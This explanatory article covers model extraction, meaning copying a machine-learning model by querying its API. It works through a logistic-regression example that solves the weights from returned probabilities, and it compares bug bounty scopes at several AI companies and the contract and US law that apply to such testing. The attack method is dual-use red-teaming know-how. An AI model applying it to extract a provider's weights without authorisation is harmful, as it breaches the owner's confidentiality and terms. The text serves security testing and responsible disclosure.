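# Testing and reporting model extraction flaws: how far a security tester may go

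## What model extraction is and why proving it is awkward

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or part of one, by sending it queries through its normal interface and working backwards from the answers. Security researchers study it as an attack on confidentiality, since it can expose models that companies keep private while selling access to them. Some companies invite outsiders to look for extraction flaws and report them. These testers face a difficulty that most security flaws don't pose, because the most convincing proof of extraction is a working copy of the model.

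A model here is a mathematical function. It takes an input, such as an email or a question, and returns an output, such as the label "spam" or a passage of text. The output depends on the model's architecture, the plan of the calculation, and on its weights, the numbers in that plan that training sets. The example below has three weights, while a large language model has billions. Anyone who has both the architecture and the weights can run the model on their own machines, without usage fees or limits.

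Outsiders can normally use a model only through a query interface, or API. The customer's program sends an input to the owner's server, which runs the model and returns the output. Some interfaces return only the answer, while others add a confidence value or even the raw scores used to calculate it.

The most obvious reason to keep a model's weights secret is money. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that searching for a good design often costs more than the final training run, and that collecting the training data is expensive too. Someone who copies the model avoids most of these costs. Developers also cite safety. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company gave competition and the "safety implications of large-scale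 models" as reasons for not disclosing the model's size and design. Someone with a copy can study it offline or fine-tune it for harmful purposes, as the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes, and the owner's access controls no longer apply. The US standards institute NIST (2025) adds that extraction is often a step towards another attack, since many attacks get stronger once the attacker can read the weights.

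### File theft, parameter extraction and behaviour copying

People use "model stealing" loosely, for three things that a tester has to keep apart.

One way to steal a model is to take its weight file. If an owner leaves a cloud storage account open by mistake, a stranger can download the weights without querying the model. Any other confidential file could be stolen the same way. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* classifies such a theft as ordinary information disclosure and uses "model stealing" to mean inferring a model's weights or architecture from interactions with it.

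In parameter extraction, the attacker sends queries to a model and computes its weights, or exact facts about its architecture, from the outputs. This can recover a small model completely. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete recovery impractical for language models with billions of weights, but partial recovery possible. Carlini and colleagues had already recovered the final layer of some of OpenAI's models, with the company's prior approval, and afterwards deleted the data.

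In behaviour copying, the attacker collects the target's answers to many prompts and trains another model to answer in the same way, without copying the target's weights. Researchers also call this functional extraction, and a company that catches a competitor doing it usually calls it a distillation attack. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of doing this with 1,000 queries each. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights that anyone can download, and each copy started from a related model with 8 billion. The copies could not contain the target's weights, because they had room for only about a ninth of them.

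Published definitions of model extraction differ. NIST defines it by its aim, which is to learn a model's architecture and parameters. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying language models that grade other models' work, divides extraction from language models into copying their functionality and recovering their components. If a tester reports "model extraction" without further detail, the reader may therefore think of a different flaw from the one the tester meant.

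### Accuracy and fidelity

A copy can be good in two ways, and Jagielski and colleagues gave them separate names. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. If $O$ is the target, $\hat{O}$ the copy and $y$ the correct label for an input $x$, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)].$$

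Suppose a spam filter sorts ten emails and makes one mistake, flagging a genuine invoice. A copy that sorts all ten correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 90%, because it disagrees with the original about the invoice. A copy that makes the same ten decisions as the original has an accuracy of 90% and a fidelity of 100%. Someone who wants a free spam filter cares about accuracy, but fidelity matters more for slipping messages past the original, because only a copy that makes the same mistakes shows which spam the original would miss.

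Jagielski and colleagues use "functional equivalence" to mean perfect fidelity on every possible input. A functionally equivalent copy can still have different weights, and for many kinds of network, queries alone cannot recover the original ones. For example, some networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If the weights and bias feeding into one unit are doubled and the weights leading out of it are halved, the network's outputs stay the same, so an outsider cannot detect the change. The owner may therefore have lost the model completely even if the extracted weights look quite unlike the originals.

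Equivalence is also hard to check. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks always agree is NP-hard, even with both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case. NIST's summary describes extraction itself as NP-hard, but the theorem is about checking equivalence. In practice, testers report how often the two models agree on a sample of inputs.

Another limit is that a copy made by training can do the job well and still differ from the original on many inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using the target's own training set. The copies still agreed with the target on only about 93.4% of test images. Fixing the random starting weights and the order of the training data raised agreement only to 93.7%. On random noise, it was around 60%. The target was one small classifier with an accuracy of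 about 90%, so these figures are no guide to other models.

A copy of a current language model can also score well on accuracy and poorly on fidelity. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the Model Leeching method produced a copy with an average accuracy of 61.05% over six tasks, close to the best result of 61.12%. Its fidelity score was the lowest of any method, 0.073 against a best of 0.349, probably because Model Leeching trains the copy only on the bare answer from each response, so the copy never sees the target's phrasing. Fidelity here measures textual similarity, not agreement on labels, so part of the gap may be a matter of style. Accuracy is also weak evidence of copying, because a model developed independently could score 61% too.

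### Solving a model from its answers

The field dates from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Learning theorists had already asked how much one can learn about a function by querying it, and Lowd and Meek had a method for simple linear classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues studied the question in commercial services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others had begun to let customers upload data, train a model on it and get predictions through an interface. Some also let customers charge other users for each query. Most of these interfaces returned a high-precision confidence value along with the label.

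The confidence value gives the model away. A logistic regression, one of the commonest simple models, multiplies each of its $d$ inputs by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and squeezes the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d + b)}}.$$

Anyone who sees $p$ can recover the sum inside the brackets, which equals $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the $d$ weights and the bias, so $d+1$ independent queries are enough to solve for all $d+1$ unknowns.

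With $d = 2$ three queries are enough. Suppose the hidden values are $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = -1$ and $b = 0.5$.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$, so $w_1 = 2$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$, so $w_2 = -1$ |

Apart from rounding error, the attacker now has the model and can predict its output for any input. At (1, 1), for example, the sum is 1.5 and the probability is 0.8176. "Independent" here means that the three points do not lie on one line. If the attacker had queried (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the third answer could have been calculated from the first two.

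Tramèr and colleagues ran this attack on logistic regressions that they had trained on various public data sets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices of the time. The number of queries depends on how many input values the model takes, not on how much data it was trained on, so a model that was expensive to train can take no more queries to copy than a trivial one. On Amazon's service, they extracted a model that recognises handwritten digits with 650 queries in 70 seconds. Decision trees, which sort inputs by a series of yes-or-no splits, needed a different method and up to 4,013 queries on the service BigML. In all of these cases, the copy matched the target on every input they tried. Withholding the confidence values gave the owner only some protection. Attacks that used labels alone needed up to 100 times as many queries,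 but their copies still matched the targets on more than 99% of inputs.

They also extracted a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and used the copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in the original's training data. They estimated that the same reconstruction through the original interface would have taken about 800,000 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked models they had trained in their own Amazon and BigML accounts, so they took no one else's model. They told the affected services about the flaw in February 2016.

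### Why a full proof is a problem

Outside testers often want to test a model that belongs to someone else, so what they may do to it depends on the owner's rules. A disclosure policy is an organisation's published statement of what outsiders may test, how they may test it, and where to send their findings. A bug bounty also pays for valid reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for disclosure policies and bug bounties at 264 AI companies and distinguished the two by payment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) makes the same distinction in its *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*.

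Many policies contain a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to the rules. A contracted red team is a group the owner hires to attack its systems, and its permission comes from a contract rather than from a public web page. Whoever sends the report, someone at the receiving organisation has to triage it, which means first checking whether the flaw is real, whether the rules cover it and how serious it is.

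For ordinary bugs, CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, written for federal agencies, allows testers to use an exploit only as far as they need to confirm the flaw. They must not take data out, and they must stop once they have confirmed the flaw or come across sensitive material, including trade secrets. CISA and partner agencies in the US, Japan, the Netherlands and the UK repeated this principle of minimum exploitation in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). The principle works well for the open storage account. The tester lists the file names and notes that one of them is a weight file. The person on triage checks the same setting and sees the same list, so both can confirm the flaw without downloading anything.

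No single query marks the point where permitted use turns into taking the model, because each query may be one that any customer is free to send. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) observe in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that single extraction queries often look like normal use, so their detector compares batches of 1,500 queries with the service's usual traffic. It flagged every batch that consisted only of extraction queries, with false alarms on 0.3% of innocent ones, but it caught only 59% of batches in which one query in twenty came from an attacker. In the later benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the same detector could hardly tell ordinary traffic from an attack that drew its queries from a fixed pool of public questions. So a tester can't count on the owner to notice the extraction and stop it.

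A tester who fully proves the flaw has also extracted the model. In the example with three unknowns, the query that completes the proof reveals the last weight, $w_2$. The tester could skip that query. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0) reveal $b$ and $w_1$, which let the tester predict that (2, 0) will return 0.9890. If the interface returns that number, the tester has shown that weights leak without learning anything about $w_2$.

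Larger models rarely have a clear point at which extraction succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights. After 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs. After 1,112 queries, a tenth as many, it agreed on 98.17%. A tester who stopped there to show restraint would still have copied nearly all of the model's useful behaviour. With language models, more queries don't always give a better copy. In the benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the accuracy of the Model Leeching copy fell when the budget rose from 1,000 queries to 10,000. So neither the tester nor the person on triage can judge the size of the loss from the number of queries.

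## Finding out whether a programme accepts extraction reports

Before sending any queries, a tester should check the owner's rules to learn whether they cover the model, which kinds of extraction they cover, what result counts as a valid finding, and where to send the report. Owners call what they will accept "in scope" and everything else "out of scope", and they apply these labels separately to products and to types of flaw. A report on an in-scope product can therefore still be out of scope because of the type of flaw it describes.

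### Few companies have a rule on extraction

Piao and colleagues, whose study appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, took their 264 companies from the market analyst Gartner's product lists. For 96 of them (36%), they found no way to report a flaw, not even an email address. Another 21 published a contact address with few or no rules. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among companies that supply models, however, about half mentioned AI, and only 8% had no reporting channel.

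Model extraction comes up ten times in these policies, nine times as in scope and once as out of scope. Piao and colleagues count it among the flaws that companies accept most consistently, probably because it threatens their intellectual property. Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, were in scope only three times out of eleven. But the 90% acceptance rate for extraction is based on only ten entries, and it would have been 75% if two more companies had excluded extraction. Those entries come from at most ten of the 264 companies, so a tester who picks a company from the list will most likely find no answer in its policy. The count also combines all kinds of extraction, so a tester can't use it to work out whether a company that accepts reports of leaked weights also accepts reports of a behaviour copy.

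Safe-harbor clauses were also more common in policies that mentioned AI, appearing in 67% of them (roughly 32 of 48) and in 18% of the others (roughly 22 of 120). Mentioning AI doesn't itself protect anyone, but companies with fuller policies tend to include both. A third of the policies that mentioned AI had no safe-harbor clause, so a tester has to look for the clause itself. How much legal protection the clause gives is a separate question.

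The largest group in the study, 115 companies, had a reporting channel but had not updated their rules for AI. Of these, 49 used an outside bounty platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Both platforms have added AI flaws to the categories on their report forms, so a tester may find a suitable category even though the company has never agreed to accept such reports. Some companies in this group still act on reports of AI flaws. The coding tool Cursor had no rule on AI flaws, but its makers fixed one that let an attacker run code through the tool's AI agent. That flaw had an ordinary security consequence, and the person triaging an extraction report may not see one.

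Piao and colleagues followed policy changes up to August 2025 and could not see the rules of private programmes, which only invited testers can read. Google and OpenAI have opened new programmes since then.

### Google: from exact weights to complete ones

In October 2023, Google published criteria for reports about its AI products. For model theft, it accepted attacks that recovered the "exact architecture or weights" of a confidential model. It excluded attacks that recovered them imprecisely and thefts of models that weren't confidential. Piao and colleagues name Google and Microsoft as the first companies to put extraction in scope, both in 2023, seven years after Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated it on commercial services.

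The word "exact" ruled out copies of a model's behaviour, however good. Read literally, it also ruled out some extractions that were complete in practice, because a functionally equivalent copy can have different weights from the original. Google probably wouldn't have rejected a report on that ground, but the wording allowed it to. The criteria also didn't make clear whether partial results counted, such as the exact weights of a single layer.

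Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still used the same criteria in March 2025 and set payments from $100 to $13,337 depending on the attack's probability and impact. On 6 October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced a separate reward programme for AI in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the change as a way to give researchers clearer rules.

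The new rules on model theft are narrower. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* describes the category as security problems that could let attackers steal "complete, confidential model parameters", with exposed Google APIs as the example. VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* uses almost the same phrase, with "detailed" added. This description no longer mentions architecture, and one layer of weights is not complete. But the 2023 criteria described attacks that had recovered the weights, while Briefly's version describes problems that *could* let someone steal them, so a tester might satisfy it by showing the way in without taking everything. This difference affects when to stop, since a rule that pays only for a finished extraction encourages testers to finish, and it is a good reason to read Google's current page rather than a summary.

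The programme pays up to $5,000 for model theft, compared with $15,000 for leaking sensitive data, according to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. The top base payment, $20,000, is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications as flagship products and puts AI Studio in a lower tier. Testers must verify their findings before submitting them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

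### OpenAI: two bounties and an email address

A tester with an extraction finding could plausibly send it to OpenAI in three ways.

The first is OpenAI's security bounty, which runs on Bugcrowd. As of November 2025, its rules excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses, unless they had a further security effect on a covered service that OpenAI could verify directly. The rules listed jailbreaks, invented answers and code that runs inside the intended sandbox as examples of excluded issues, but didn't list extraction. An attack that calculates weights from probabilities uses numbers that the interface returns alongside the text, so a tester could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover it, but OpenAI makes the final decision.

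This bounty has by far the highest payments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports base payments of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, including ChatGPT and the API, and up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. A year earlier, the Bugcrowd page advertised a maximum of $20,000. The bounty has no separate category for extraction, so none of these figures is specific to it.

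The second way is by email. In the same rules, OpenAI says it may reward academic research on the disclosure of model weights "in some very limited cases", and it asks for research papers rather than bug reports. It extends its safe harbor, a promise of protection, to research on model issues that follows the policy. The policy also requires researchers to stop and delete the data if they reach confidential OpenAI data, which is a difficulty for anyone studying the weights.

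OpenAI (2026) added the third on 25 March, when it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as ordinary security flaws. Its proprietary information category covers model outputs that reveal proprietary information about reasoning, and flaws that expose "other OpenAI proprietary information". Weights are proprietary information on any normal reading, though OpenAI doesn't name them. Quinn gives the top payment as $7,500 in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*.

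ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* lists general conditions that a finding must also meet. The flaw must be reproducible, able to cause material harm, and fixable through a clear set of steps. An interface that leaks weights through its probabilities could meet the last condition, because the owner can round the probabilities or stop returning them. Behaviour copying fits that condition badly, because it uses the ordinary answers that customers pay for, which OpenAI can't withhold.

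Reporting to the wrong OpenAI bounty probably does little harm, since the company's two teams pass reports to each other. According to SecurityWeek, the safety programme follows the security bounty's rules with several additions, so a tester should read both sets. Piao and colleagues listed OpenAI among eight companies that sent AI issues to a separate, unpaid channel, but for OpenAI that is now out of date for some of those issues.

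### Microsoft and Anthropic

Microsoft's AI bounty covers the consumer versions of its Copilot assistant and Bing's generative search. The category closest to extraction is "inferential information disclosure", meaning information an attacker works out from a model's behaviour. Microsoft pays $4,000 to $30,000 for these flaws, depending on the flaw's severity and the report's quality, but nothing for flaws below the top two severity levels. When Microsoft last revised the rules, on 26 November 2024, it removed the bounty's own list of flaws, so a tester now has to check the separate severity classification to see where model stealing belongs.

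Microsoft also bans automated tests that generate "significant amounts of traffic", without giving a number. The few dozen queries needed to extract a simple model would go unnoticed on most services, but the tens of thousands that Tramèr and colleagues needed to extract a face recognition model might well break the rule. Microsoft prohibits any use that violates a service's own terms, so a tester has to read those too.

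Anthropic's current bounty rules, published on 7 May 2026, cover flaws in the company's infrastructure and code and exclude problems with what the models write. They don't list extraction as either covered or excluded. A tester could report leaking weights as a flaw in the code that serves the model, and the person triaging the report could treat it as a problem with the model's responses.

Even on the friendlier reading, some of the other rules are hard to reconcile with extraction. Anthropic requires a working proof of concept but allows testers to exploit a flaw only as far as they need to prove it. It also tells them not to retain any data they collect. Someone solving equations for weights has to keep the model's answers at least until the calculation is done, and it isn't clear whether answers to a tester's own queries count as collected data. That would be a good question to send to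 the address Anthropic gives for asking whether research fits the rules.

Anthropic's other bounty, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, does not solve the problem because it is for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get past the model's safeguards whatever the request.

### 0DIN, which pays for flaws in other companies' models

0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty for generative AI, has the clearest category for extraction, although it doesn't own the models it buys reports about. In June 2026, its *Program Scope* listed "Weights and Layers Disclosure" at $15,000, its highest price, and defined it as extracting or deducing a model's learned parameters and architectural details. "Deducing" fits extraction by query, and the definition doesn't require the parameters to be exact or complete.

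The covered models include products of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others. 0DIN marks the weights category as not applicable for BLOOM, an open model, because anyone can download its weights.

0DIN can't give permission on a model owner's behalf. In its general bounty rules, Google likewise tells testers that it can't authorise tests of Google-branded sites on behalf of the partners who own them. A tester who wants 0DIN's $15,000 for a flaw in a Google model therefore still needs to know what Google allows.

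### Two findings under seven sets of rules

The table gives the most natural reading of each programme's wording for two hypothetical testers. One has recovered a single layer of a confidential model exactly, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's approval. The other has trained a smaller model on the target's answers until it behaves much like the target. In practice each organisation decides whether to accept a report, usually at its sole discretion.

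| Programme and date of rules | One layer, recovered exactly | Behaviour copy | Top payment in the nearest category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google AI programme, October 2025 | Probably not, since the parameters must be complete | No | $5,000 |
| OpenAI security bounty, November 2025 (payments November 2026) | Unclear | Probably not | $100,000 before bonuses, for any exceptional flaw |
| OpenAI research by email, November 2025 | Yes, as a research paper | Unclear | No fixed sum |
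| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Probably, as proprietary information | Probably not, since no clear steps would fix it | $7,500 |
| Microsoft AI bounty, November 2024 | Possibly, if Microsoft rates it severe enough | Unclear | $30,000 |
| Anthropic bounty, May 2026 | Unclear | Probably not | No category |
| 0DIN, June 2026 | Yes | Probably not, unless it reveals parameters | $15,000 |

The second tester has almost nowhere to report a finding. Companies object strongly when a competitor copies a model's behaviour, but none of these programmes clearly offers to pay an outsider for showing that this is possible. The first tester has several options, but could lose the best one by assuming that one company's rule applies at another.

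### What to do before the first query

Programme rules change often enough that relying on an old copy is risky. Piao and colleagues counted 205 changes to AI-related rules at 46 companies between 2018 and 2025, and more than half changed what was in scope. Companies also close whole channels. Anthropic has closed its older disclosure programme to new reports and sends testers to its bounty. According to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026), Google's open-source bounty stopped taking reports of product flaws on 1 October 2026 because automated and mostly invalid reports had overwhelmed the reviewers. Google pointed researchers to its other programmes.

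Some changes to a programme affect what happens to a report after the owner accepts it. Google announced in *Expanding Transparency* that it will automatically publish reports to its main bounty that are submitted from 1 December 2026 and earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaw and a waiting period has passed. A model-theft report at the $5,000 rate would earn too little to be published automatically.

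The following order of steps avoids most wasted work, and it keeps the tester from sending queries that nobody has allowed.

1. **Find out whose model it is.** Many AI products run on a model from another company, and the maker of the product may have no right to let anyone attack it. If the product's maker won't say which model it uses, ask before testing. If the weights are already public, there is no secret to extract.

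2. **Get the current rules from the owner and save a dated copy.** Many websites have a small file called security.txt that says where to report flaws. OpenAI's gives its Bugcrowd page, its disclosure policy and an email address. The date can decide a dispute: Anthropic, for instance, applies the policy that was in force when the tester disclosed the flaw.

3. **Look for extraction under its other names.** It may appear as model theft, disclosure of weights or parameters, proprietary information, or inferential disclosure. "Prompt extraction" is something else, namely getting a model to reveal the hidden instructions its operator gave it, and 0DIN pays only $100 for that. Check whether the owner wants exact weights, complete weights or any weights at all. If the owner excludes the planned kind of extraction, don't test it under that programme.

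4. **Compare the testing limits with the plan.** The ones most likely to cause trouble are limits on traffic, on keeping data and on breaking the terms of service. Check for a safe harbor, and whether it covers research on models as well as on websites and code.

5. **If anything is still unclear, ask in writing and wait for the answer.** Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all invite questions from testers who are in doubt. The question should be specific enough for a yes or no, for example: "May I send up to 500 queries from my own account to this model, to show that the probabilities it returns reveal some of its weights? I would calculate no more than ten weights and keep the answers until you have confirmed the finding. Does your safe harbor cover this?" A general question about whether "model extraction" is in scope may get a yes from someone who has a stolen file in mind.

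6. **Without a yes, leave that model alone.** A company that doesn't reply hasn't agreed to anything, and the same goes for the 96 companies with no channel to write to. The tester can still study the method on another target, either a model that anyone can download or, as Tramèr and colleagues did, one trained in the tester's own account. Work of this kind can show that an interface design leaks, and the tester can then take that result to the owner and ask again.

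## What contracts and the law allow

A tester with a bounty programme's permission may still face legal risk. Querying the model requires an account, and to open one the tester accepted terms of service that very likely forbid extraction. The bounty policy applies in addition to those terms, and it can be unclear which takes precedence. Computer-crime, copyright and trade-secret law also apply, and a company can't suspend them by promising not to sue.

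### The account terms forbid even an attempt

A customer who signs up for a model's API usually accepts a main agreement, a usage policy and extra terms for particular services. If the account belongs to the tester's employer, the employer is the customer and is responsible for what the tester does with the account.

The services agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025 is the most explicit. Customers promise not to "Reverse Engineer" the services, and the agreement's definition of that term includes "model extraction or stealing attacks". They also promise, with narrow exceptions, not to use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so a tester should check that it still contains both clauses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply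 to individual users of ChatGPT, forbid attempts to discover the "underlying components of our Services, including our models". They also forbid collecting output automatically, which rules out most extraction methods on a consumer account.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to attempt to train competing models or to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services". These terms date from 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* had recorded no change to them by 21 October 2026. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter about copying a model's behaviour, as it forbids using outputs to train any AI model, competing or not, "without prior authorization from Anthropic".

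Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid developing competing models and attempting to "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services", such as "parameter weights". The summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists the same two bans.

All three companies forbid the attempt as well as the result. Unless the owner gave permission, a tester who calculates only one weight has therefore broken the contract, just like one who calculates them all. Taking less does reduce the harm, and so what the company could reasonably claim.

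Behaviour copying is slightly easier to defend, at least with OpenAI. A tester who trains a small copy, measures it and deletes it could argue that the copy never competed with anything. OpenAI also lets customers train classifiers on its outputs if they don't distribute them. But the ban on extraction attacks has no such exception, so copying a model to prove that it can be copied would probably still break the agreement. The argument would fail with Anthropic, because its *Usage Policy* covers all models, not only competing ones.

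The most likely penalty is losing the account. In principle, the company could also claim damages. OpenAI's 2025 agreement caps these at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, but the cap doesn't apply to "willful misconduct", which OpenAI could argue includes deliberate extraction. Anthropic's agreement has a similar cap without that exception. Under both agreements, the customer may also have to cover claims that other people bring against the company because of the forbidden use, and the cap doesn't apply to those claims. Both companies can also ask a court to order the tester to stop.

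### When the bounty rules and the account terms conflict

OpenAI tells bounty testers to follow its bounty policy and any other relevant agreements, and adds that "in case of inconsistency, this policy takes precedence." Under a competing clause in the services agreement, that agreement is the entire agreement between the parties and replaces all earlier or simultaneous ones. The services agreement also has a list of which documents prevail in a conflict, and the bounty policy isn't on it. The order form comes first, then the service-specific terms, the main agreement and OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's *Service Terms* likewise take priority over the main agreement.

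Where the bounty policy clearly permits a test, the tester probably has the better argument. OpenAI wrote the policy to invite people to do things its ordinary terms forbid, and few judges would look kindly on a company that sued someone for accepting its invitation. But the precedence clause only matters if the policy and the terms conflict. The security bounty doesn't mention extraction, so it doesn't conflict with a contract that bans it, and the ban stands.

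A tester studying leaked weights has a stronger argument that the work is allowed, because OpenAI offers to reward some research papers on that subject. The offer comes directly after its promise of safe harbor for research on models, and it would be odd for OpenAI to reward research it considered a breach of contract. This is still an inference from two neighbouring sentences, and a written answer from OpenAI would be stronger evidence.

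Anthropic's bounty policy has no precedence clause to settle conflicts with the company's other terms. Anthropic's commercial terms replace all other understandings about the service. Apart from updates that Anthropic publishes, the parties can amend those terms only in a document that both sign, so an email from the person on triage isn't enough. The ban on competing models has an exception for what Anthropic "expressly approved", but the ban on reverse engineering has no exceptions.

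The *Usage Policy* exempts work "within the scope of an authorized bug bounty program" only from its section on breaking into computer systems. A different section bans training models with Claude's outputs without prior authorisation. So a tester who wants to demonstrate behaviour copying needs Anthropic to authorise that specifically. Written approval would make it hard for Anthropic to win a lawsuit over the approved test, even without two signatures. It helps to name the clause when asking, for example "Do you approve this test despite section D.4 of the commercial terms?"

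Researchers put the question to Google, which answered in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* in 2024 that its prohibited-use policy for generative AI and its bounty rules are "complementary". The policy has exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Google said these allow security researchers to report flaws through the feedback buttons in its products, although it prefers reports through the bounty. This clarifies the prohibited-use policy, but the ban on extracting weights is in the API terms. On a cautious reading, a Gemini tester has to satisfy all of these documents or get Google to waive the ban in writing.

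### What a safe harbor leaves open

A safe harbor rules out legal action only by the organisation that offers it, according to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*. It doesn't bind a cloud company that hosts the model or the owner of another model in the same product.

Some promises of protection are also weaker than they look. Anthropic protects testers who, "in our sole determination", have made a good-faith effort to follow its policy, and it requires them to comply with all applicable laws. Where the law is unclear, testers can't be certain of complying. HackerOne instead recommends that the organisation and the researcher try to agree on what counts as good faith, and that the organisation not withdraw protection afterwards.

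A company can't order prosecutors to drop a case, but it can tell them that it authorised the test. This would matter a great deal because liability under the main US computer-crime statute depends on authorisation.

A promise not to sue doesn't keep the tester's account open either. Anthropic monitors use of its models and may slow, suspend or end a customer's access if it suspects a violation. OpenAI may suspend a business customer without notice if it considers that necessary. An authorised extraction test can look exactly like an unauthorised one to an automated detector. Anthropic asks bounty testers to register with a HackerOne email address and put their HackerOne name in a header on every request. This should help staff recognise the traffic if the tester appeals, but Anthropic doesn't promise that its detectors will ignore it.

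Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implied threat of a ban discourages people from studying flaws in AI systems. Until companies remove that threat, a tester should use an account that nothing else depends on. A tester who is banned should appeal and wait, because opening a second account breaks Anthropic's policy, and continuing after a ban can also turn a contract problem into a computer-crime problem.

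### Unauthorised access

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Victims can also sue, generally if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. An extraction tester normally has a valid account and sends requests that the interface accepts, so the issue is whether breaking the terms of service makes that access unlawful.

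Working out a model's weights from its answers probably doesn't exceed authorised access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access. Under the ruling, a user exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits, such as particular files or databases. Misusing information from a permitted part is not enough. A tester who solves for weights never opens the weight file and uses only the answers the server returns. But the court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier.

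A tester faces greater legal risk once the owner has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act. Power Ventures still lost because it kept accessing Facebook after the company withdrew permission by letter and tried to block it.

A tester who hasn't violated the Act can still be liable for breach of contract. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and the same appeals court found in 2022 that this probably wasn't unauthorised access. Later that year the trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

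In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline cases under the Act where the evidence shows good-faith security research. To qualify, the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a manner designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. HackerOne uses essentially the same definition. Testing whether an interface leaks weights fits this definition well, but running the copied model afterwards to save on usage fees does not.

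The policy is an instruction to the department's lawyers. It gives researchers no right they can enforce in court, the department can change it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or companies that sue. It lowers the risk of a federal charge, which was already small for a tester working within a bounty's rules.

### Getting round technical protection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Decrypting a protected file is the standard example. Extraction through ordinary queries doesn't fit easily, because the tester sends permitted requests and does arithmetic on the answers. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training process produces them rather than a human author. The risk is greater for a tester who defeats a login check or decrypts a model stored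 on a phone, though decrypting the model is closer to file theft than to extraction by query.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions from section 1201. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs if the researcher works on a lawfully acquired device or has authorisation from the owner or operator of the computer on which the program runs. A tester running a program on their own laptop can meet the first condition, but a model behind an API runs on someone else's server, so the tester would need authorisation to use the exemption.

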